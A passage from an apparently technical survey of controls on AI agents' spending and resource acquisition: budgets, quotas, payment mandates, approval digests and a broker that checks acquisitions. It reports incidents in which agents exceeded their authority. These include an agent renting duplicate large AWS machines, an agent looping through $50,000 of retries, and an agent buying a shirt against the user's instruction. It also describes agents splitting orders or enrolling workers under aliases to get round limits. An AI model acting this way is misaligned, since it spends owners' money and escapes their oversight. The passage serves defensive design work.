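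*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) puts a similar rule into a working Python library. Its budgets cover tokens, tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. If the parent's budget limits a resource, the child's must too. The library has no list of model prices, so the dollar limit works only if the developer's own software reports dollar costs.

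Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $2,000 could give a child −$500 and end up with $2,500. The two allowances would still have added up to $2,000, so a check on the sum alone would have missed the problem. The same version let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. The published experiments with Concordat tested a rule about customer confirmation and did not test its budgets, so the case for the budgets rests on the design.

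### Tokens and machines

Computing power is harder to cap than spending on a card, because the amount used is often known only afterward. Ye and Tan point out that a provider reports the total tokens for a model call when the call ends. Software outside the model can refuse the next call but can't stop a large one halfway, which is how an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens could use 56,000.

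Reserving a maximum helps here too. Concordat limits each response to the tokens that remain. If the budget also counts input, a long input could still push the total over the limit, but the software can measure the input before sending it and reserve that length plus the longest permitted response. Calls running at the same time each need their own reservation.

The equivalent for rented machines is a quota, which limits how many machines an account may run and how large they may be. A quota applies when a machine is requested and needs no billing data. It also limits spending indirectly. If an agent may run two servers at no more than 5 cents an hour each, they can cost at most $2.40 a day, plus any charges for data traffic or other services.

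### Late bills and automatic increases

Many cloud budgets rely on billing data, which arrives late. If spending continues until the bill shows that the cap has been reached and something acts on it, then

overshoot ≤ highest spending rate × delay

where the delay runs from the moment of spending to the moment when the spending really stops. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that billing data at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can lag by up to 24 hours. For a server at $5 an hour, that means an overshoot of at most $120, and an owner with a $2,000 limit could simply set the alarm at $1,880.

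A spending alert that arrives a day late can be acceptable even for fairly large losses. Ye and Tan describe a team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025 and ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days. The agents spent about $4,300 a day, so an alert a day late would have prevented most of the loss. But one agent reached $50,000 an hour in 2026, and at that rate a 24-hour delay could cost $1.2 million.

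AWS also offers budget actions, which can block further use when spending crosses a threshold, but they depend on the same delayed data. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose usual bill was $10 to $15 a month, until attackers stole its access keys and made $14,000 worth of AI model calls in a day. A practitioner discussing the case said a budget action could have taken hours to apply, long enough for the attackers to spend the entire amount.

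Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a case in which a Google Cloud budget gave even less protection. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of 10 Australian dollars. An attacker used an exposed key to make more than 60,000 requests overnight, running up a bill of 25,672.86 Australian dollars. The charges also exceeded a separate spending cap of $1,400. Tech & Business adds that an account upgrade took effect when the account crossed a $1,000 threshold, and that Davies ultimately did not have to pay the bill.

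A spending limit that rises automatically with the bill does not cap spending. Automatic top-ups cause the same problem with prepaid balances. If a lamp shop's prepaid card reloads $500 whenever its balance falls below $50, its AI planner can spend as much as the owner's bank account holds. A prepaid limit therefore works only with automatic reloading switched off.

Cutting off access can also be slow. Rankiteo's *Google Cloud*, a summary of press reports from May 2026, cites tests by the security firm Aikido in which deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. At $50,000 an hour, that delay would cost about $19,000. The summary also reports that Google gave refunds in such cases but kept its policy of putting continuous service ahead of budgets set by users. That policy may suit a hospital or a busy shop, which might prefer a large bill to a sudden shutdown, but it suits an experimental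 agent much less well.

The table sorts these tools by whether they stop spending.

| Tool | What triggers it | Delay | Does it stop spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget alert | Billing data | Up to a day | No, it notifies someone |
| AWS budget action | Billing data | Hours, up to a day | Yes, but late |
| AWS alert on the launch of a large machine | A log of requests | Minutes | No, it notifies someone |
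| AWS policy that forbids large machines | The request itself | None | Yes, for those machines |
| Google Cloud budget, as Davies had set it | Spending on the account | Not reported | No |
| Deleting a Google Cloud key | A person or a script | Up to 23 minutes | Yes, for use through that key |

For a fast agent, only the tools in the table that act on the request are reliable. An owner who wants a hard dollar cap has to build one in front of the cloud service that reserves each request's highest possible cost before passing the request on.

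### Two runaway agents

In May 2026 an AI agent tried to scan DN42, a hobbyist network where volunteers practise with the kind of technology that connects the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the attempt from the network members' point of view. The agent introduced itself on 9 May, asked the administrators to register it, and mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. It also said its instructions did not allow it to write code in shared repositories.

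Its AWS key had no comparable restriction. According to InfoQ, the agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated all of these machines and services. The operator stopped the agent after about a day and reported a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. Kelly, writing for a software vendor, points out that all of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements.

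A quota on machine size would have stopped this agent at its first request for a 48-processor machine. A limit on the number of machines would have prevented the duplicates, but five of the large ones would still have been expensive. A budget alert would have arrived at about the time the operator saw the charge on the card. A quota would have worked even with this agent, though the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might also have picked a smaller server.

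*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the other incident, which comes from Mandiant's report and involved no attacker. A financial-services company had an agent that corrected discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

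A quota on machines would have been useless here, because the agent rented none. A limit per payment would probably have failed too, since the calls cost only about $3.30 each on average. A limit on repeated attempts would have worked best. Stopping after ten paid calls on one record would have kept the loss to around $33. A total cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after roughly 150 calls, if the software counted each call when the agent made it rather than when the bill arrived.

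The DN42 agent, by contrast, could have run up a large bill with only a few calls, because each one could start several expensive machines. An agent that can rent machines and pay for calls therefore needs both kinds of limit.

### Stopping in the middle of a job

The main objection to hard limits is that they waste what the agent has already spent on unfinished work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, call usage limits a "quick but naïve fix" and report complaints from users who lost much of their token allowance to incomplete responses. If the lamp shop's planner reaches its cap after spending $400 on advertisements but before buying the lamps, the $400 is wasted because the shop has no lamps to sell.

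Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, traces the problem to how operating systems treat programs. Limits come from outside the program, and nothing weighs the value of continuing before it ends. Foster argues that agents need budgets that are tied to their goals and that they can consider while they work.

Ye and Tan's experiment with 50 logic puzzles shows that a tight limit can lower agents' success rate. Agents that had 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70% of the puzzles, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86% and used 75% more tokens. In the faster setting, 26% of attempts ran out of time and 30% failed overall, so most of the failures were probably timeouts.

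Agents without limits also waste resources. In the last of the four experiments, agents drafted messages for 24 urgent crises. Those with a quality target and a limited number of rounds used 23% fewer tokens than those without limits, with no significant loss of quality. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

An early warning can avoid much of the waste. Ye and Tan calculate what fraction of each resource and of the available time the agent has used, and suggest a warning when the largest fraction reaches 80%. For the lamp shop, the warning would come at $1,600, preferably counting reservations as well as payments. The planner can then finish the most valuable step and drop the rest. The hard cap has to stay in place because the planner might ignore the warning. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often exceeded tight token budgets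 given in their instructions.

Saving an agent's state limits the work lost if it runs out of budget despite the warning. When a Concordat agent runs out, the software supplies a result for any pending tool call and keeps the conversation in a form that can resume. If the owner then approves more money, the agent can continue from the same point instead of paying to repeat its work.

However, stopping the planner doesn't necessarily stop its costs. A rented server keeps accruing charges after the agent that rented it has halted, and Tech & Business mentions a user in Japan who said their bill grew from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused the service. The software therefore needs a list of everything the planner has rented and enough money in reserve to shut those things down properly, which is a good use for the 10% to 15% that Ye and Tan hold back.

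Dividing the budget better at the start would make sudden stops rarer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a method in which an AI agent estimates how much quality each extra dollar would buy on each part of a project, and an ordinary optimisation algorithm then divides the money. In their experiments, this preserved more of the quality of a run with an unlimited budget than letting an agent divide the money directly. The advantage was greatest for complex projects with tight budgets. For the lamp shop, such a method might have taken into account that advertising is worth nothing without stock.

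### Budgets for actions that cannot be undone

Money is a poor measure of some risks. Registering a company may cost less than an advertisement, but it is much harder to reverse. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a separate budget for irreversibility, in a framework for military AI agents. Each tool call *a* has a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1, and the total after *t* calls is

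I(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*aₜ*)

When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorizes it to continue. This is meant to catch a series of steps that are each minor and permitted but together commit the operator to something serious.

The lamp shop's owner might set a budget of 1 and give an advertisement a score of 0.1, the company registration 0.6 and the storage lease 0.8. The planner could place several advertisements and register the company, but it would pause only after signing the lease, because the formula counts a call after the agent has made it. The reservation rule would prevent this by adding a requested step's score before allowing the step. Sahoo also requires agents to present their planned calls with the projected total, which would also work if somebody checked the projection.

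Sahoo's worked example has eight surveillance drones, each with a budget of 5, and a group budget of 25. The individual budgets total 40, which breaks the rule that children's allowances must add up to no more than the parent's. The group limit still holds if one counter adds up all the drones' scores and can pause every drone. This lets a drone with a difficult job use its full 5 while others use less, whereas dividing the group budget equally would give each drone only 3.125. But the drones must stay in constant contact with the counter, which is difficult over a contested river.

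The scores are the weakest part of the proposal. Unlike dollar amounts, they depend on judgment, so two careful people could score the storage lease at 0.3 and 0.8. The numbers in Sahoo's example are invented for illustration. Adding scores is also questionable, because ten advertisements at 0.1 each would use as much of the budget as one completely irreversible act. A list of steps that always need approval would avoid both problems, although it would miss the gradual accumulation that the budget is meant to catch.

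## Tying an approval to one specific step

A list of steps that need approval is useful only if each approval has clear limits. If the owner approves the lamp-shop planner's request to rent a server, that approval could cover one small machine for a month or a dozen large ones for a year. The usual remedy is to have each approval permit only one exact tool call.

### From proposal to receipt

Renting a server at $20 a month might go through these stages:

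1. The planner proposes a complete tool call, which includes the hosting company, the size of the machine, the price and the term.
2. The gate holds the call. The software reserves the money and saves the planner's state, so that the task can resume from the same point even if the owner takes two days to answer.
3. The owner sees the details of the call on a screen that the planner cannot change.
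4. The owner approves. The software records who approved the call, when they did so, and a digest of the call. A digest, also called a hash, is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different code.
5. The gate calculates the digest again and compares it with the recorded one. It also checks that the approval has not expired and that the money is still available. It then marks the approval as used and sends the call.
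6. The software compares the hosting company's receipt with the approval, and alerts the owner if the company, the price or the number of servers differs.

The screen in the third stage has to show the call itself, because the planner's summary may leave out something important, such as a 12-month term. If it did, the digests would still match, but the owner would have approved a term they never saw. Ordinary software can turn most calls into readable text without a language model.

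An approval for one step should also leave the agent's general permissions unchanged. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may approve what, gives the example of a company whose purchasing agent has standing limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. A manager approves the digest of that exact proposal, and a second person must also approve it because it exceeds $25,000. The payment can then go ahead, but the same two limits apply to the agent's next proposal. When the protocol permits a payment, it issues a one-time credential tied to the digest, the reserved money and an expiry time, so the agent can't use it to pay for anything else.

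### What an approval has to fix

The table lists what the approval for the server should contain and what could happen if each item were missing.

| Item | For the server | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | One named hosting company | The planner pays a different company, perhaps one that an attacker recommended |
| Amount | $20 a month and $60 in total | The price rises after the owner approves, or the company adds extras |
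| Purpose | One small server for the shop's website | The planner uses the approval for a server that does something else |
| Expiry | 24 hours after approval | The planner rents the server weeks later, when the shop no longer needs it |
| Number of uses | One | A repeated attempt, or a second agent, rents another server |

Purpose is the hardest of these to enforce because software can compare names or amounts much more easily than intentions. The approval can name the exact item and the task it belongs to, but limiting what the server does while running requires separate controls on the server.

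Limiting how many times an approval can be used is difficult because agents try again when something fails. If ordinary software loses its connection after placing an order, it can resend the order with the same identifying number, which lets the supplier recognise the duplicate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may instead make a new plan. It might alter the order, split it in two or switch to another tool, and the new request would not carry the old number. An exact digest would block the altered order until the owner approved it. But the owner might well approve it without knowing that the first order had gone through, so the approval screen should also show any earlier attempt whose outcome is unknown.

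In another case from the same paper, a permission to buy one item passes to two purchasing agents. Each stays within its limit of one, but together they buy two. Reserving the purchase before either agent orders prevents this, just as reserving money prevents them from overspending together.

Agents can also exceed the user's permission when they hand work to each other. The lamp-shop planner might tell a purchasing agent to prepare an order, and that agent might place it because everything is ready. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, tests for this problem on ordinary tasks with no attacker. Under its rules, an agent may pass on the user's permission or narrow it, but finishing the preparation doesn't authorize anyone to pay. The gate should require the owner's approval and not accept one agent's instruction to another as a substitute.

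A small change can invalidate an exact approval. If the supplier raises the price of the lamps from $900 to $901, the planner has to ask again, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them. The owner could avoid this by approving a range, such as up to $950, but would then know less about what the planner will buy.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, supports both exact approvals and approvals within limits. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, are continuing to develop it. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. The signature shows who signed the record and reveals any later change to it.

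AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy particular goods, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Either kind can be closed, covering one finished order, or open, setting limits for a future order. The original version of AP2 used a "cart mandate" for a specific order and an "intent mandate" for conditions set in advance.

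The protocol divides the work among five roles, although one company can fill several of them.

| Role | In the lamp purchase | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The planner | Assembles the order and drafts the mandates |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen in the owner's banking app | Shows the mandates to the owner and obtains consent |
| Merchant | The lamp supplier | Checks that the checkout mandate matches the order and any limits on sellers and items |
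| Credential provider | The owner's digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate before releasing the means to pay |
| Merchant payment processor | The supplier's card processor | Checks that the payment credential is for this order |

AP2 expects the shopping agent to use a language model but forbids the trusted surface from using one. The other three may use one, but all the checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, so a persuasive message from the planner should have no effect on the checks.

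### The $900 stock purchase

The planner first fills a cart with 60 lamps at $15 each, delivery included. The supplier returns a signed checkout, a record of the order that commits the supplier to these goods at this price. The planner then gets a list of the owner's payment methods from the wallet and picks a card.

Next, the planner drafts the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. The checkout mandate contains a digest of the supplier's checkout. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page requires the payment mandate to include the same digest, which ties both mandates to this order, and to state the payee, the amount and the card. Amounts are in cents, so the payment mandate gives the price as 90000.

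The owner reads the mandates in the banking app and confirms with a fingerprint, and the app signs them. The remaining steps follow the sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The planner sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token, a code that stands in for the card. The planner then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier compares the checkout mandate with the current order and asks its card processor to take the payment, and the processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. If the supplier raised the price to $950 after the owner approved, the new checkout would have a different digest and the mandates would no longer match it.

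The purchase ends with two signed receipts, one from the supplier for the order and one from the processor for the payment. Each includes the digest of the corresponding mandate, so in a dispute, anyone holding the mandates and receipts can link the order, the approval and the payment. The supplier sends the order receipt to the planner. The planner's software can't alter the receipt without invalidating the signature, but it could fail to pass it on, so the owner's software should treat a missing receipt as a warning.

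### Buying while the owner is away

If the owner would rather not be available whenever the supplier has a sale, the planner drafts open mandates for the owner to sign in advance. These might allow the purchase of 60 lamps, in brass or black, from either of two suppliers, for no more than $900 by Friday. They also contain the planner's public key, which others can use to check the planner's signature, so another agent that copied the mandates could not use them.

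When the planner finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the owner's open ones. The supplier checks the goods, and the wallet checks the payee and the amount. If either can't tell whether the order meets the owner's limits, it can return an error that brings the owner back to approve the order directly.

According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate* page, the order has to contain exactly the permitted number of items, and the planner can't split one open mandate across several orders. Buying 30 lamps from each supplier would fail even if it were cheaper. The designers say a future extension could allow splitting, but only if it also prevented duplicate orders.

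An open mandate could still be dangerous if the planner used it for two complete orders. The specification forbids a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. It is odd to rely on the shopping agent to follow this rule, because the mandates are supposed to control that agent, and AP2's *implementation considerations* describe the protocol as constraining agents that may not be trustworthy. The wallet could enforce the rule more reliably by refusing to issue a second token for the same mandate.

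For regular purchases, the owner can allow a mandate to be used repeatedly and set a total budget for it. Whoever verifies the mandate then has to add each new payment to the earlier ones and compare the sum with the budget. Each budget covers only one mandate, so an owner who signs two mandates with budgets of $2,000 each has allowed $4,000 of spending. The lamp shop would still need a cap that covers all its mandates.

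The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but one of its examples is 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, and its example is 1000.00. If the owner's software writes $2,000 as 200000 cents and the wallet reads that number as dollars, the budget becomes $200,000. Faults like these are normal in an early version of a standard, but anyone using this one should test the limits with small amounts first.

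AP2 covers most of what an approval should specify. A closed payment mandate must include the payee and amount, and the digest identifies the order. Expiry is optional, although the specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. There is no standard field for purpose, so a mandate for a server doesn't limit what the server may run.

Like a prepaid card, AP2 would not stop the planner from opening a free payments account. It might also let the storage lease through as a $150 purchase, because it leaves the contents of a checkout to other standards, and the landlord's checkout might list only the first month. Both steps still need a gate that can recognise them without relying on a payment.

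### Approvals that go stale

Even an exact approval can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, gives an invented example of a company that authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Server maintenance problems stretch the negotiation with a seller's agent over several days. Meanwhile, someone at the company realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the permission system. But the buying agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and closes the deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

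Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation before closing a deal, and that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period. Either would have helped here. But an agent that fails to check its limit may also fail to ask for confirmation, so it would be safer for a gate outside the agent to read the current limit just before the company commits itself.

Version numbers make this check simple. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that the system approves under version 41 of an agent's authority. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The software that guards the final step then rejects the order because version 41 is no longer current. Shajari tested the method only with a simulated broker.

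In the hardware example, cutting the limit to $10,000 would have created a new version, and the gate would have stopped the deal. It would also have stopped an $8,000 deal approved under the old version, even though it was within the new limit. Shajari's design lets the system evaluate such an order again under the new version. This causes a short delay, or means asking the owner again if a person has to decide.

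*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that cancelling an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already sent. If the lamp-shop owner withdraws permission for the stock order one minute after the supplier receives it, only the supplier can stop the order. A cooling-off period helps because it gives the owner time to notice a mistake that the automatic checks missed.

An approval can also become outdated because the agent changes. The owner might trust the planner with open mandates after watching it work for a month, and then the developer might replace its language model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that each grant of authority should list the kinds of change to the agent that leave the grant valid. After any other kind of change, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is within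 the agreed limits. This would be annoying if developers updated their models every week, but it seems reasonable for an agent that can spend money unsupervised.

### Account permissions that outlast an instruction

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a different mismatch. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the retailer weeks earlier through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act in someone's account without their password. The retailer accepts the order because the access token from that connection still permits purchases, and only the company that provides the agent received the instruction not to buy.

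The user never approved this purchase, but connecting the account had much the same effect as approving every possible purchase in advance. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent's provider can show the instruction. These records can all be accurate without settling the dispute, because none of them links the charge to the task the user set.

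Luitel proposes sending the limits with the task. The agent's provider would turn the request into rules, such as "search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and do not pass purchasing power to another agent", and the user would approve them before the agent started. The provider would then sign a record connecting the rules to the user's account, the agent and a random task number. Every company involved would store that number. The retailer would check the rules before accepting payment and refuse the order if they banned buying, even if the access token allowed it.

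AP2 supplies part of this. A retailer that required a checkout mandate would have rejected the shirt order, because the user had signed nothing that allowed it. But if the retailer also accepts orders through its ordinary website, an agent with a saved card can order there without a mandate. Luitel adds that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their records.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work on ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that connect all the companies involved in a purchase.

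An owner can solve the most obvious part of the problem without waiting for retailers or legislators. While the lamp-shop planner is only comparing suppliers, it can use accounts with no saved card and no credit. The owner can add a payment method when a particular order is ready for approval and remove it afterward.

### Developers' rules on acquiring resources

Developers also train models to follow written rules about acquiring resources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, classes resource acquisition and spawning sub-agents as high-risk activities, alongside hacking, deception and self-modification. These activities are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". The document also forbids models from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal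 in itself. A model may rent a server that the shop's website needs, but not a spare one in case it becomes useful.

OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and added and retired some sections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Developers who rely on the exact wording about resource acquisition should cite the 2025 rule by its date.

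The 2025 version also requires the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" for complex tasks. The scope sets which subgoals the model may pursue, how much time, money, data and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording it in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, any restrictions on them, the latest time, the maximum cost and additional details. Every scope needs an end time, after which the model must stop until the user confirms a new scope. Sub-agents must work under the same scope.

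One of OpenAI's examples shows how a consumer agent should ask before buying. A user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant lists the details, including the flights, three nights in a hotel, local transport, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It asks whether they are right before it books anything.

The user's answer approves a group of purchases, much like an open mandate. It fixes the total cost and the deadline, but not the airline, the hotel or the price of each booking. That is probably a sensible compromise for a trip, since asking about every taxi would be tiresome, and OpenAI warns that too many confirmations could lead users to approve everything automatically. This kind of approval would be less suitable for acquiring something like a credit line.

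The word "explicitly" matters for the lamp shop because the owner's instruction to run an online shop doesn't mention a payments account or a company. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI tells models not to pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. The account comes close to being required, since an online shop can hardly sell anything without taking payments, but in many places an owner can sell lamps without registering a company. On a strict reading of the rule on resource acquisition, the planner should ask about both, and asking twice in three months is a small burden.

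OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so a model may fail to follow these rules, just as it may fail to follow a spending limit in a prompt. The scope record is more promising because OpenAI intends the platform to use it for enforcement as well. Software outside the model could treat the maximum cost as a cap and block every call after the end time.

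## Controls on accounts, staff and legal standing

A spending cap does not stop a planner from acquiring resources that are free. The lamp-shop planner could open ten payments accounts, advertise five jobs and appoint a sales agent on commission without spending any of its $2,000. These steps matter because they let the planner do more later, such as send someone to collect a parcel.

Zhu and Wang prove that lowering the spending cap doesn't enforce a rule that an agent may have only one active worker. With any budget above zero, the agent can enrol two workers for free, which stays within the budget but breaks the rule. The rule needs a separate check that counts workers.

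Other rules restrict which resources the planner can hold at the same time. An owner might let it hold either the shop's customer list or an account that sends bulk email, but not both. Software that checked each acquisition separately would allow both, so enforcing the rule requires software that tracks everything the planner holds.

### Six stages from request to use

Zhu and Wang's design, from September 2026, puts a broker between the agent and the companies that supply it. The broker is trusted software that places orders and receives whatever comes back. Before the task starts, the owner signs an "envelope", a set of rules about what the agent may hold at any one time. An order for a $20 read-only machine then goes through six stages:

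1. **Propose.** The agent names the provider, the product, the purpose and the most powerful result it expects. If the envelope allows this, the broker issues a permit to place the order. The permit doesn't allow the agent to use what arrives.
2. **Reserve.** The accounting software sets aside the $20.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker saves a record of the order and then sends it with an identifying number. After a lost connection it resends the order with the same number.
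4. **Quarantine.** The delivery, including any password, goes into a vault that the agent cannot open.
5. **Resolve.** The broker ignores the product description and reads from the provider's records what the machine can really do. If a detail is missing, the broker assumes the most powerful possibility consistent with the evidence. If it can't work that out, the machine stays locked.
6. **Activate.** The broker adds the machine to everything the agent already holds and checks the whole collection against the envelope. If it passes, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

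Activation is the decision to let the agent use a resource it has already obtained. Even after activation, the broker checks again before each protected use and issues a permit for that use alone. If the owner changes the rules on Tuesday, a handle from Monday stops working until the broker has checked the machine under the new rules.

The main check comes after delivery because order records can't show what access a delivered machine has. Two orders may have the same price, permissions and receipt, yet one brings a machine with read-only access and the other a machine with administrator access. Software that checks only the records must treat both orders the same way, so it either accepts a dangerous machine or rejects a harmless one. To avoid this, it has to inspect the delivery or have a reliable guarantee that limits what the delivery could contain.

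### A machine, four workers and a refund

When the $20 machine comes with an administrator's credential, the first four stages go normally. The broker discovers the credential at the fifth stage and refuses activation at the sixth. The owner has paid for a machine that the agent can't use, but loses only $20 if the provider won't exchange it.

The agent is allowed one worker (here, another software agent) but uses aliases to enrol four free ones. The second stage doesn't block them because there is no money to reserve. But the broker traces all four aliases to the same controller. It activates the first worker and refuses the other three because each would raise the count to two. All four enrolments exist at the provider, but three remain in quarantine.

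If the agent may hold only one credential, a refunded credential still counts toward that limit. The broker refuses a second until it has authoritative evidence that nobody can use the first any more. The agent's own statement that it deleted the credential is not enough.

Temporary credentials don't remove this problem, because a machine that keeps running after a refund can keep renewing them. AWS describes how programs on an Amazon machine get new credentials before the old ones expire.

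### Why splitting an order gains nothing

Splitting means dividing one acquisition into parts that each fall below a threshold. Zhu and Wang prove that splitting gains nothing under their design if certain assumptions hold.

The proof first removes the differences between one order and the same order split into several. Before each check, the broker discards order numbers, aliases and batch boundaries, but keeps every actual resource and the identity of whoever controls it. Let H be what the agent already holds and Δ what a plan would add. Enrolling four workers in one order or in four gives the same Δ, so the check on H and Δ together gives the same verdict.

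The agent might still try to activate a forbidden Δ one piece at a time. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang require every rule in the envelope to be "downward closed", meaning that a rule that allows a collection of resources must also allow any smaller or weaker one. "At most one worker" has this property. Suppose that H and Δ together break the rules, and that the agent has activated every piece of Δ except the last. When the broker considers the last piece, the collection under review contains all of H and Δ, and perhaps more. If the rules allowed that collection, they would also allow H and Δ alone, which they don't. The broker therefore refuses the last piece, if not an earlier one.

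The agent keeps any earlier pieces, since each was within the rules when the broker activated it. The argument also depends on the agent losing nothing in the meantime. If the agent gives up a worker, the broker starts again from the smaller collection and may accept a replacement.

A second grant of permission doesn't reset the count if it has the same issuer, controller and version of the rules as the first. But under Zhu and Wang's definition, each issuer has a separate count. If the lamp shop's owner and a business partner each signed an envelope allowing one worker, the planner could have two workers.

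Downward closure also excludes some sensible rules. An owner might want to let the planner hold a payments account only while an accountant can see it. Removing the accountant's access leaves a smaller collection that the rule forbids, so the rule can't go in the envelope and would need a separate mechanism.

### The assumptions and the tests

The most demanding of Zhu and Wang's eleven assumptions is that every acquisition, delivery and protected use passes through the broker. If an agent opens an account in an ordinary web browser, the proof doesn't apply to that account. The profile they tested excludes general command-line access, direct network access and unregistered tool servers. Many coding agents depend on command-line and network access, so a developer would have to route that access through the broker or remove it, which would make the agent much less useful.

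Zhu and Wang also assume that the broker can trace every alias to its real controller. This is fairly easy inside one company's cloud account but much harder on the open internet, where the same planner could register with ten email addresses. They accept that the guarantee against splitting does not hold without this tracing. They also assume that providers' records are authentic and the broker's database never saves only part of a transaction.

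The main tests covered paid services, usage quotas for online services, computing environments, credentials and new agents, with eight unsafe sequences and four harmless ones for each. The prototype allowed all 20 harmless sequences and refused all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten just before use. A separately written checker produced the same results and detected all 89 records the researchers had deliberately altered.

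Six simpler checks, which used only information such as the price or the permissions on the request, accepted all 40 unsafe sequences. Zhu and Wang designed the sequences to pass these checks, so the result illustrates their argument about order records but doesn't measure how often real payment systems fail.

The most realistic test started local containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Its tool calls went through parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Gemini, but no language model chose the calls. Both harmless runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe runs started a container without authorization. The checks took a median of about two milliseconds for a complete sequence, without network or storage delays.

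Getting the necessary information is likely to be harder. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public specifications and other sources for each of the 39 facts that activation needs. The fact was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 cases, so each adapter would have to collect most of these facts from the provider's systems. The proof gives good reason to trust the broker's logic, but it doesn't show how many providers will cooperate.

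### Amazon's permission to attach a role

AWS has a narrower control of the same kind: it requires a separate permission, called PassRole, to attach an identity to a server. The identity is called a role, and it carries permissions that programs on the server can use. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that applications typically run with different permissions from those of the developer who creates them. If AWS did not require PassRole, a planner that was only allowed to start servers might start one with an administrator's role and then act through it.

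In the $20 case, the owner could let the planner pass only a read-only role. AWS would then refuse to launch a machine with the administrator's role, so there would be nothing to quarantine and no bill. Because AWS enforces the rule, it would still apply if the planner bypassed the owner's broker when placing an order.

The PassRole permission is easy to set too loosely. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that an asterisk in place of the role's name lets the holder pass any role in the account. AWS advises that the roles a user can pass should not grant more permissions than the user already has. It also notes that the role is passed as part of the launch, not in a separate request. A gate therefore has to examine the launch request, because there is no "PassRole" call to intercept.

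PassRole controls which role a machine gets. It doesn't count the planner's machines or affect free workers at another company. Zhu and Wang would keep it, along with a similar control in Google's cloud, and use its decisions as evidence when their broker works out what a new machine can do.

### Sub-agents

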